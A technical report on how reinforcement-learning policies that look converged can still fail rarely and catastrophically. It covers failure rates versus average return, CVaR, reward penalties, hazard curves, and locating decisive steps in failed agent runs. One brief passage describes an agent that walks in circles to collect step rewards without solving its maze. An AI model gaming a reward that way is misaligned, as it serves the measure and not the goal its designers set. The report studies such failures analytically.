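# Reliability and catastrophic failures of converged reinforcement learning policies under changed conditions

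## Policies, episodes and convergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action based on what the program observes. Today this rule is usually a neural network. Engineers train policies for robots, games and language models, and mostly judge a policy by its average reward.

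A policy can reach a high average reward, hold it for the rest of training, and still end a small share of episodes in a fall or a crash. A *catastrophic failure* is an outcome like these that the people responsible have declared unacceptable in advance, whatever the reward. Slightly different conditions can make such failures much more frequent.

### The training loop

The running example is Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard test task in which a simulated two-legged robot with a torso, legs and arms must walk forward as fast as it can without falling over. At each step the policy receives 348 numbers that describe the robot's *state*: the positions and velocities of its parts, their inertia, and the forces at the joints and from contact with the ground. The policy then outputs an *action*, 17 numbers between −0.4 and 0.4 that set the torques at the joints. The simulator advances the simulation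 by 0.015 seconds and computes a *reward*. The reward is 5 points if the torso is still between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high, plus 1.25 points for every metre per second of forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts.

An *episode* is one run of the task. It begins with the humanoid upright, its torso 1.4 metres above the ground, with random noise of at most 0.01 added to each position and velocity. It ends when the torso leaves the permitted range, which nearly always means a fall, or after 1,000 steps, about 15 seconds of simulated time. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is the *trajectory*, and the total reward along it is the *return*. Staying up for a whole episode earns 5,000 points before any reward for walking, while a humanoid that falls at step 100 ends with roughly 500.

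Training tries to raise the expected return. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions, here in slightly different letters:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{i} \gamma^i\, r(s_i, a_i), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_I}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (s_0, \pi, p)}\; R(\tau)$$

Here $r(s_i, a_i)$ is the reward at step $i$ of trajectory $\tau$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (with $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain total). The distribution of starting states is $p_I$, and the dynamics $p$ give the probability of each next state after an action. $J(\pi)$ is the *performance* of the policy $\pi$. It is an average for a particular $p_I$ and $p$, so changing the floor or the starting posture changes its value. Nobody can compute it exactly for a task like the humanoid, so researchers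 estimate it by averaging the returns from a finite set of episodes.

A random seed sets the initial weights of the network, and the first policy falls within moments. The policy acts for some number of steps while the training program records states, actions and rewards. An update algorithm then uses this record to adjust the weights slightly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The updated policy acts in turn, and the cycle repeats until the budget of steps runs out. One run therefore produces a long sequence of policies, and a saved copy of any one of them is a *checkpoint*.

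### What a flat learning curve means

A learning curve plots average return against the number of training steps. In a successful run the curve climbs and then flattens, and practitioners call a policy from the flat part *converged*. Echevarrieta and Arza's group replaced this visual judgement with a rule. They trained policies on seven control tasks (not including Humanoid), with 30 seeds per task, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that updates a policy from data it has just collected. They extended every run by half its planned length to give a plateau time to appear. By their rule, convergence starts roughly at the first policy whose average return lies within one standard deviation of the best return still to come, provided that another such policy follows within a window of a tenth of the run. The rule can only be applied after the run, because it depends on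 later returns.

Every quantity in that rule is an average return under training conditions. A policy that has converged in this sense may still be suboptimal, act incorrectly in some states, or change its behaviour with further updates.

A converged policy is not necessarily optimal. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) compared several exploration methods on *HalfCheetah*, a task in which a two-dimensional, two-legged body has to run. All but one settled quickly on the same poor solution, in which the agent flipped onto its back and wiggled forward. Agents with random noise in the network's weights began in much the same way, but kept exploring and found a better solution. Without that comparison, the other agents' flat learning curves would have looked like success. A policy could get stuck in a similar way under the humanoid's reward. If it only stood still, it would collect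 5 points a step until the end of the episode, minus at most 0.27 a step for its torques and any contact penalty, and it would have little to gain from its first clumsy attempts at a stride.

### State visitation

Whether a converged policy acts correctly in every state depends on which states it has encountered. Its *state visitation* is how often it reaches each state under given conditions. A humanoid that walks well spends almost all its time steps in a narrow band of states, with its torso near vertical and its legs somewhere in the gait cycle. It spends few in deep leans and stumbles, and none in the states after a fall, because the episode ends at the fall. Stopping there is common practice, as *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes, because it makes better use of simulated steps.

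The states a policy visits also determine the data it learns from. Suppose a humanoid is close to falling in one of every 1,000 steps. A batch of 2,000 steps then contains about two near-falls, and the rest is ordinary walking, which will dominate the update. As the policy gets better at avoiding near-falls, its training data contains fewer of them.

Kang explains in lecture notes on approximation why a network cannot be expected to be right in every state. There are far more states than adjustable weights, so making the estimate for one state more accurate makes the estimates for others less accurate, and someone has to specify which states matter most. Kang's argument concerns estimates of future reward, but it should also hold for a policy network, since it uses the same weights for all states. In practice, how much each state matters usually depends by default on how often the policy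 visits it. An error in a state that the policy hardly ever reaches barely lowers the average return, so training does little to correct it.

There are partial exceptions. Some algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience, so later updates can still use the falls of earlier, less capable policies. Most also add randomness to the actions during training, which pushes the body into states slightly off its usual path. The survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) uses the term *coverage* for the problem of whether the resulting data are enough to improve the policy. For continuous control, it lists exploration that is simultaneously stable, safe and efficient as an open problem.

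A learner also seems to need data from its own mistakes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) discusses an experiment on Atari video games in which a copy of a high-performing policy was trained further, but only on data from a frozen snapshot of the original. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, even though both the data and the starting policy were good. It probably began to misjudge some states and, because it never acted in the games itself, got no experience that would correct those errors. A learner that acts on its own policy gets this correction, but only for states that the policy reaches.

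### Behaviour on the plateau

The same study measured how much a policy changes while its score stays the same. Schaul's group used deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate. A single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, each update still changed it in about 5% of states. When the group asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

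Part of the cause is that each update uses a small batch of experience but also shifts the network's outputs for states outside that batch, as *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes. Much of this churn may be harmless. In Schaul's data, it was lower where the gap between the best and second-best action was wider, so many of the switches in best action probably happened where the choice mattered little. The humanoid is a different case because its torques vary continuously, and no single best action flips from one update to the next.

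More direct evidence from continuous control is less reassuring. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from different stages of training with three popular algorithms. They applied 1,000 alternative single updates to each policy, differing only in the batch of data used, and ran every updated policy once. They then measured the share of updates after which the return fell below half of its most common value. This share was zero or close to it for many policies, but reached roughly 10% for others. It could differ widely between policies with the same average return after an update.

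In trajectories from the walking task Walker2d, a failing policy and a successful one from the same starting point moved with a similar gait and collected reward at almost the same rate, until the failing one made a sudden misstep that ended the episode. The failing policy had acquired this misstep without becoming worse at walking in general.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, found comparable spreads in PPO policies after 60 million training steps. When only the batch used for a single update varied, the resulting returns had a standard deviation of about 106 points in the four-legged Ant task and about 799 in Walker2D. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks have different reward scales, but in both tasks the policy was still changing in ways that matter after its returns had plateaued.

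### Three kinds of unreliability

Results like these are easy to misread because "unreliable" has several meanings in this field. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes variation between training runs, variation over time within a run, and variation across episodes of one fixed policy, and proposes metrics for each.

Variation between runs means that identical code can produce different results with different seeds. An engineer might train the humanoid ten times and get eight policies that walk and two that still topple at once. Chan's group remark that performance during training is often bimodal, with one cluster of scores near the starting level and another near the plateau. Even runs with equal scores may have found different solutions. When Rahn and D'Oro's team blended the weights of two similarly good policies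 from different runs, the blends often performed very badly, whereas blends of two policies from the same run typically did not. This unreliability is a property of the training method, so it matters a great deal to anyone comparing algorithms but less to someone who already has a policy that works.

Within a single run, the score can rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how far the latest policy's return had dropped from the best so far, as a fraction of the gap between that best return and the run's average. Across all stages of training, the median drop was 0.02 in a lunar-landing game and 0.44 in Walker2d. The last checkpoint is therefore often the wrong one to keep, although some software libraries return it by default. In the converged stage, choosing a checkpoint by separate test episodes gave a better policy than taking the last one in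 81% of untied comparisons where the drop was small and 97% where it was moderate. However, the test measured average return over as few as five episodes per checkpoint, so a policy that falls once in 200 episodes would usually pass it without falling.

Once the engineer has picked a seed and a checkpoint and training is over, the policy's weights are fixed. The same humanoid policy then runs 1,000 episodes, walking to the end in 990 of them and falling in the other ten. Because the policy is identical in every episode, the different outcomes come from the starting noise of 0.01 and from any randomness in the choice of actions or in the environment. A better seed or checkpoint would give a different policy, whose failure rate would have to be measured separately.

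From here on, this report covers this last kind of unreliability, in a policy that no longer changes. Evidence about the other kinds bears on it only indirectly. The 10% that Rahn and colleagues report is a share of updates, not of episodes. They ran each updated policy from one fixed start with no randomness, so a policy that fell would have fallen every time. Their work does suggest that some policies with good average performance are close to failing. Rahn and colleagues think such policies may also perform badly under small disturbances in use, though their experiments on single updates do not test that.

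*Changed conditions* are any differences between training and use in the starting states, the dynamics, the observations or the execution of actions. For the humanoid, these could be a slight lean at the start, a slippery floor, an error in the measured height of the torso, or torques that arrive a step late. Training fitted the frozen policy's weights to the old conditions, and usually the only evidence that the policy is reliable is a flat learning curve. How much can we infer about rare failures under the new conditions from a good average under the old ones?

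## Performance and reliability

A policy's average return doesn't determine how often it fails, even if conditions are the same in training and use. Over the same set of episodes, average return is the mean total reward per episode, while the failure rate is the fraction of episodes in which the policy fails.

*Performance* is the expected return $J(\pi)$. To define a failure rate, someone first has to fix the set $F$ of trajectories that count as catastrophic failures. For the humanoid, $F$ could contain every trajectory in which the torso drops below 1.0 metre. In other tasks the definition may combine several conditions. The *failure rate* is the probability that an episode's trajectory falls in this set:

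$$q(\pi) = \Pr_{s_0 \sim p_I,\; \tau \sim (s_0, \pi, p)}\left[\tau \in F\right]$$

*Reliability* is $1 - q(\pi)$. Like performance, it depends on the starting states and the dynamics, so a reliability figure means little unless those conditions are stated. It also depends on episode length, since a humanoid with some chance of falling at every step is more likely to fall in an episode of 10,000 steps than in one of 1,000.

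If successful episodes return $G_{ok}$ on average and failed ones $G_{fail}$, the link between the two quantities is

$$J(\pi) = G_{ok} - q(\pi)\,(G_{ok} - G_{fail})$$

Each failure lowers the mean return in proportion to the return lost. That loss depends on the reward function and on when the failure happens, and it may have little to do with how severe the failure is.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and each step survived earns 1 point. Policy A fails in 10% of its episodes, always at step 950, so its mean return is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 950 = 995. Policy B fails in 1% of its episodes, always at step 50, so its mean return is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 50 = 990.5. Policy A has the higher mean return even though it fails ten times as often.

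A loses 50 points per failure and B loses 950, so the two means would be equal only if B's failure rate fell to about 0.53%, one nineteenth of A's. Counting failures per step walked instead of per episode barely changes the comparison, because both policies survive for nearly all of their steps. The step numbers are invented, and finding out when real policies tend to fail would take measurement, but the humanoid is rewarded in the same way, with 5 points for each step it stays up. If a fall breaks the robot, it does so whether it happens at step 50 or step 950.

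### The average of the worst episodes

A common remedy is to look at the worst episodes instead of all of them. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average return of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. Chan and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $X$ is the return and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the return that marks off the lowest share $\alpha$. If many episodes have exactly the same return, as in the example, the average has to run over exactly the worst share $\alpha$ and no more.

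In the worst 1% of episodes, policy A always fails at step 950 and policy B always fails at step 50, so their CVaRs at 1% are 950 and 50. A's lead over B is much larger on this measure than on the mean. Averaging over a larger share of episodes doesn't change the ranking. For the worst 10%, CVaR is 950 for A and 905 for B, and A stays ahead up to 100%, where CVaR equals the mean.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
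|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 1% |
| Reliability | 90% | 99% |
| Mean return | 995 | 990.5 |
| Median return | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 950 | 50 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 950 | 905 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average return of the worst episodes. This is useful when a low return is itself the harm, as it is for an investor. CVaR does not measure how often a policy fails, so a policy that fails often but late in the episode can still have an excellent CVaR.

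### Metrics for spread and risk

CVaR came into use as a reliability measure in this field largely through the work of Chan's group. They distinguish variation over time, between training runs, and across repeated runs of a fixed policy. For each, they propose the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) as a measure of dispersion and CVaR as a measure of risk. They prefer the interquartile range to the standard deviation because it doesn't assume a normal distribution and a few outliers hardly affect it. This insensitivity to outliers is a drawback for measuring rare failures, which are themselves outliers. Policies A and B, for example, both have an interquartile range of zero. Chan's group added CVaR to cover the tail that the interquartile range leaves out.

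They then compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks, including Humanoid, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task. They froze the last checkpoint from each run and ran it 30 times for 1,000 steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but both ranked relatively poorly on dispersion and risk once the policy was fixed. They also compared four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games, including Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and IQN, which estimates the whole distribution of future reward. Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics.

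These results are a good reason not to choose an algorithm by its median alone. They don't show that SAC or TD3 policies fail more often, because the metrics measure returns and don't define failure. Thirty runs would also be too few to reliably detect rare failures, since a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 74% chance of completing 30 episodes without failing.

### Reward design for cyber defence

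*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) applied these metrics to agents that defend simulated computer networks, and its results include a real counterpart to policies A and B. Such agents usually learn from dense rewards, which penalize many network states and defensive actions at every step. The paper compared these with three sparse rewards. The *sparse positive* reward gives 1 point for each step in which the network is secure and nothing otherwise. The *sparse negative* reward deducts 1 point when the worst outcome occurs, and the third reward combines the two.

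Returns from different reward functions aren't comparable, so the group scored every policy by the number of compromised machines per step, where lower is better. They used the highest number reached during each step, because an attacker can compromise a machine and the defender can restore it before the step ends, which the ordinary reward doesn't count. For each reward function, they trained 25 policies and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

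In Yawning Titan, an abstract network of 2 to 50 machines, rewards that did better on average also did better in the worst runs. With the larger set of defensive actions, agents trained on the combined sparse reward had an average of 2.00 compromised machines, and 2.16 in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 6.21 and 6.52 for the most elaborate dense reward. Subtracting a constant from the sparse positive reward so that it was never above zero made little difference, which suggests that the sparse reward's advantage doesn't come from its sign.

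The second simulator, MiniCAGE, models a company network in which an attacker moves from user machines through an enterprise subnet to an operational server. In this simulator, performance and reliability diverged.

| Reward used in training (PPO) | Compromised machines per step, average | Worst 5% | Attacks on the server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
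| Standard dense | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |

The sparse positive reward gave the best average, but its worst 5% of results were clearly worse than those of the standard reward, and the attacker reached its final target about nine times as often. Policies trained with DQN also had a better average but a worse tail under the sparse positive reward. The ranking also depended on whether the average was a median or a mean. When Bates and colleagues scored the policies with the standard reward, the sparse positive ones had the better median (−0.97 per step against −1.09) but the worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99).

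Which policy is more reliable depends on what counts as a catastrophic failure. The sparse positive policies confined the attacker almost entirely to user machines. The standard policies let it take control of enterprise machines about 22 times per episode, compared with 1.3 for the sparse positive policies, but nearly always kept it from disrupting the server. Bates and colleagues suggest that better exploration might improve the sparse policies' worst episodes. They also consider that sacrificing enterprise machines may be the best way to protect the server, but regard this as untenable for a real network.

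The server figures need some caution because they are average counts, which a few episodes with many attacks could produce, and they don't fit the scores perfectly. The standard reward deducts 10 points for an attack on the server, yet the sparse positive policies score worse under it than the combined policies, which had nine times as many server attacks. The group bases its general recommendation mainly on the averages, and advises using sparse rewards that match the goal and that the agent encounters often. It adds that sparse rewards work here partly because each episode starts with a secure or nearly secure network, so the agent collects reward from the beginning.

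### Would a correct reward make the mean sufficient?

Some gaps between return and success are caused by the reward and not by averaging. One could argue that A beats B on average return for this reason, since the reward should include a penalty for falls if they matter. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a maze task in which a language model wrote the reward function and gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and collected a high return, but solved the task only about 5% of the time.

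The objection rests on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. In a 2021 paper, Sutton and three co-authors claimed that a single reward signal can also represent aversion to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes that claim and disputes their view that maximising one cumulative reward is preferable to methods that use several objectives or treat risk explicitly.

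Risk aversion over returns would not rank policy B above A, however, because it gives extra weight to very low returns, and B has the lowest ones. To rank B higher, the objective must penalize the failure itself. If each failure subtracts an additional $M$ points, the means become 995 − 0.1$M$ for A and 990.5 − 0.01$M$ for B, and B is ahead when $M$ exceeds 50. With a penalty of 1,000, B leads by 980.5 to 895, so the objection is right in this example.

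Choosing a penalty is harder before anyone knows which policies training will find. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) shows how to calculate the failure rate that a given reward tolerates. It compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. At some crash probability, driving and staying parked have the same expected return, and below it driving has the higher return. If a successful trip is worth 1 point, staying parked 0 and a crash $-M$, that probability is $1/(1+M)$. To tolerate no more than one crash in a million trips, the designer needs a penalty of about a million times the value of a successful trip.

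Knox and colleagues were able to calculate how often a policy could crash and still be acceptable under nine reward functions from research on autonomous driving, one of them written for a racing game. Seven scored a crash higher than leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. The results show that competent researchers can overlook how much risk their reward functions allow, but the survey is from 2021 and covers a small group of papers, so it may not describe driving research today.

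### How large the penalty has to be

The driving example turns on a single choice between driving and parking. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove a general version. Let $\Psi^*$ be the highest expected return that any policy can reach without regard to failures, and $\overline{\Psi}$ the highest that a policy can reach without ever failing. In simplified form, with one penalty $M$ per failed episode, their result is that the optimal policy has a failure rate of at most $\alpha$ if

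$$M \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\alpha}$$

The best policy that never fails incurs no penalty and scores $\overline{\Psi}$, so the optimal policy under the penalised reward must score at least that much. Its score before penalties is at most $\Psi^*$. Its expected penalty, $M$ times its failure rate, is therefore at most $\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}$, and dividing by $M$ gives the bound on the failure rate.

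The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the example, a penalty just above 50 was enough to put B ahead of A. But if some policy fails slightly more often than $\alpha$ and gains nearly the whole difference in return, it will still come out ahead under any much smaller penalty. A designer who can't rule out such a policy needs a penalty on the order of $1/\alpha$. The theorem also assumes that a policy that never fails exists and that training finds the optimum. The second assumption rarely holds for neural networks.

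Suppose that a humanoid can gain at most 100 points by walking recklessly, and that its owner tolerates one fall in 1,000 episodes. The penalty for a fall is then 100,000 points. A policy that falls at exactly the tolerated rate loses an average of 100 points per episode, but it loses all of them in the one episode in 1,000 where it falls.

This makes the mean hard to estimate. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the policy has a 37% chance of never falling, in which case the estimated mean includes no penalty. Each fall lowers the estimate by 100 points. Reducing the standard error of the penalty's contribution to 10 points takes about 100,000 episodes. The penalised mean is now sufficient in theory, but in practice it is a noisy way of counting falls. It would be simpler to count them directly and put a confidence bound on the rate.

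Rare falls are also hard to train against, because a policy can learn from the penalty only when it falls. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) includes a lemma that quantifies this difficulty. The paper is about language models, but the lemma holds for policy-gradient methods generally, which use sampled episodes to estimate how to adjust the weights. If the reward is zero except on an event of probability $\varepsilon$, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in any direction of adjustment. For a penalty that applies in one episode out of 1,000, this limit is about 0.03. A larger penalty doesn't raise the limit, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. Many algorithms also learn to estimate future reward, which can reduce the noise by linking the penalty to the stumbles that precede a fall.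 However, they have to learn this link from the same few falls.

One experiment suggests that the number of informative events can decide the outcome of a training run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare at first. In each run, the model learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, and with about 35 such groups the model had even odds of learning it. The experiment concerns rare successes, and the figure of 35 can't be assumed to apply to robots, but learning to recover from a rare stumble probably also depends on how many recoveries the training data contain.

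Bates and colleagues observed a related problem in cyber defence, where a reward that applies only to the worst outcome gives a defender less to learn from as it improves. In MiniCAGE, the policies whose only reward was a penalty for attacks on the server suffered the most such attacks, 4.93 per episode. Attacks were far from rare, so a vanishing signal can't be the whole explanation. A penalty of 1 point per attack evidently did not guarantee fewer attacks, even when combined with the sparse positive reward.

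Larger penalties can also cause problems. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) varied the weight of a penalty on five simulated control tasks. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to more reward and more violations, while weights from 1 to 100 usually led to less reward and fewer violations. No single weight suited every task. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalties can also make updates noisier and policies overly cautious. Knox's group discuss an extreme case in which a car learns not to move because it doesn't yet drive safely enough to justify the risk. They propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

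*Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines how to choose a constant penalty so that the optimal policy under it is also the best safe policy. Another approach is to specify the goal and the safety requirement separately. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, one reward sets the goal and others restrict which policies are acceptable, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. The designer can then state a tolerated failure rate directly, without converting falls into reward penalties. Falls remain as rare in the data, so checking the constraint takes as many episodes as before. Some researchers already report average reward and number of falls separately, as in *SafeExplorer* (2026), although its headline figure counts falls during training and is not a failure rate for the finished policy.

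A penalty also ties the reward to particular conditions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the right penalty weights depend on the environment's dynamics, which the designer usually doesn't know. If the optimal policy for a dry floor falls in one of every 1,000 episodes, the optimal policy for a slippery floor may fall much more often under the same penalty.

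## When in an episode a policy fails

Policy A failed at step 950 and policy B at step 50, and this difference was enough to give the less reliable policy a higher average return. A real policy doesn't always fail at the same step, so describing when it fails requires a probability of failure at each step.

### Hazard and survival

The *hazard* at step $t$, written $h_t$, is the probability that the policy fails at that step, given that it has survived all earlier ones. *Survival* to step $t$, written $S(t)$, is the probability that it still hasn't failed when that step ends. To survive three steps, a humanoid has to get through the first, then the second, then the third, so the probabilities multiply:

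$$S(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-h_i)$$

If an episode lasts at most $T$ steps, the failure rate is $1 - S(T)$, where $S(T)$ is the probability of completing $T$ steps without failing. A humanoid with a constant hazard of 0.00001 per step falls in about 1% of 1,000-step episodes and about 9.5% of 10,000-step episodes. Policy A has a hazard of 0.1 at step 950, and policy B has a hazard of 0.01 at step 50. Each has zero hazard at every other step.

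A tester estimates the hazard at a step by dividing the number of episodes that fail there by the number still running when the step begins. Failure counts alone can mislead, since they may fall late in the episode only because fewer episodes get that far.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to language-model agents in a game modelled on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take 1 point and end the game, or keep waiting for 2 points at the end. Taking the early point counted as failure. Of 84,540 runs, 6.2% failed at the first step and 17.6% failed overall. If the hazard had stayed at 6.2%, about 72% of the runs would have failed by step 20. The total of 17.6% implies that the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the remaining 19 steps, roughly a ninth of its initial value.

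### The step that decides a failure

Hazard reflects when a failure is detected, which can be well after the policy's mistake. The humanoid's torso has to drop 0.4 metres before the episode counts as a fall, which takes about 0.29 seconds, or 19 simulation steps, even in free fall. A policy that loses its balance on the first step will therefore show a hazard near zero at first and a peak later.

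A *fatal trajectory* is one that passes a point after which the policy can no longer avoid failure, though the fall may come many steps later. The point of no return depends on both the policy and the state of the body, since another policy might recover from the same stumble.

One way to find the point is to restart the policy from successive moments of a failed run and count how often it succeeds from each. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with language-model agents that fix bugs in software. For a run with history $h_t$ up to step $t$ (here $h$ stands for a history and not a hazard), they define the *prefix value* as

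$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t, \pi, \text{ remaining budget}]$$

At the start, $V$ is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. The drop at each step is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$, so the drops in a failed run add up to the initial success rate. The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop. The group also looks for a *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they can be confident that the chance of success stays at or below 15%.

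Their main agent attempted each of 150 programming tasks eight times, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. For the restarts, they chose failed runs on tasks the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts, since a failure is most informative when success was possible. They rebuilt the state of the software after selected steps by rerunning the recorded commands, and dropped any run in which the result differed from the original. They began with eight restarts at each of a series of widely spaced steps. Where the success rate fell sharply between two of these steps, they tested steps in between, then added restarts on either side of the largest drop. They used an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

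In the 47 failed runs analysed, the decisive step, where the agent's chances of success fell most, came a median of 28% of the way through. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In 35 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, so the agent was still exploring. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 restarts from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

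In 30 of the 47 runs, however, the chance of success fell over several steps. One step accounted for at least half of the total loss in only the other 17. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They consider the point of no return more dependable because it comes with a confidence bound. The shrinking step budget also accounts for some of the loss, since 31% of the restarts ran out of steps before finishing.

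Restarting a run finds the decisive step far more reliably than reading its record. The group asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and the models identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The group then tested 95 of the marked steps and found no drop in the chance of success at 64 of them. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested. The models and the annotator often marked the step where a wrong idea became visible, such as an edit, and sometimes marked an early mistake that had not reduced the agent's chance of success.

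The same approach should work for simulated robots, because many simulators can save and restore the full state of the body. The tester also has to restore the policy's memory, if it has one. The method needs some randomness too. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, every restart repeats the original fall, so the tester would have to sample actions from the policy or add small disturbances. The resulting point of no return would depend on how much randomness the tester added.

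### Why a policy might fail early

Some starting states are harder than others. A cart balancing a pole has less room to move if it starts near the end of its track, and a humanoid that starts in a lean has to recover before it can walk. For a coding agent, the starting state includes the task itself. Shen's agent succeeded in 68% of attempts overall. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 7 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and almost certainly would have solved every task at least once. In fact, it solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. These figures show that outcomes depend strongly on the starting state, but they don't show how early in an episode the failures come.

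A walking policy also has to get the humanoid from a near standstill into a regular stride. If this takes 50 timesteps, they make up only 5% of the data from a full episode, and updates dominated by ordinary walking could make the policy worse at starting. Once the humanoid is walking regularly, each stride returns it to states the policy has visited many times before.

Policies with memory are also at a disadvantage early in an episode, because they start without any history. For example, a humanoid that can't measure how slippery the floor is has to infer it from how its feet move. Until it has taken a few steps, it can only act as if the floor were typical of those in training. On a very slippery floor, it may fall before it has learned enough to walk more carefully.

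The coding agents lost most ground before they had finished exploring, but missing information may not be the main reason. Shen and colleagues found that the decisive action was usually an ordinary one, such as reading a file, at which the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. They suggest that how the agent interprets information may matter more than whether it has it. Coding is also a different kind of task from robot control, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a robot falls for lack of history.

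Training tends to reduce early failures. Every training episode includes the opening steps, and the earliest episodes include little else because the untrained policy soon falls. When the policy earns reward for each step it survives, an early fall also reduces return far more than a late one, as it did for policy B. A converged policy has therefore had plenty of practice at starting and a strong incentive to start well, at least from common starting states. Early failures are most likely to persist when the starting state was rare in training or when episodes in deployment begin differently from those in training.

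### Falling hazard without increasing safety

Failures can cluster at the start of episodes even when the opening steps are no more dangerous than later ones. Suppose that 5% of starting states are hard, with a hazard of 0.2 at every step, and the other 95% are easy, with a hazard of 0.0001 at every step. A tester who pools all episodes will see the hazard fall as the episode goes on, even though it is constant for each starting state.

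At the first step, the pooled hazard is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 1.0%. Each step then removes a fifth of the remaining hard episodes and almost none of the easy ones. By the start of step 21, only about 1.2% of the hard episodes are left, so the surviving group consists almost entirely of easy ones:

| Step | Share of running episodes with a hard start | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
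| 6 | 1.7% | 0.35% |
| 11 | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| 21 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 51 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |

The pooled hazard at step $t$ is

$$h_t = \frac{0.05 \cdot 0.8^{\,t-1} \cdot 0.2 + 0.95 \cdot 0.9999^{\,t-1} \cdot 0.0001}{0.05 \cdot 0.8^{\,t-1} + 0.95 \cdot 0.9999^{\,t-1}}$$

and it falls by a factor of about 45 within 20 steps, though no individual start has become any safer. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the policy fails about 14% of the time, and more than a third of these failures happen in the first 20 steps. An engineer might conclude that the policy has trouble getting going and retrain it on the opening steps from ordinary starts. That would help very little here, because an episode from an ordinary start is as risky at step 900 as at step 1. The early failures come from a small set of hard starts, and a tester who could recognise these in advance could predict the failures before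 the episode began.

The pooled curve can't distinguish this situation from one in which every start is risky at first and then becomes safer, but a tester can by running many episodes from each starting state. In the example, the tester would find two flat hazards at very different levels. If the policy instead struggled with its first strides, the hazard would fall as the episode went on, even among episodes from the same start.

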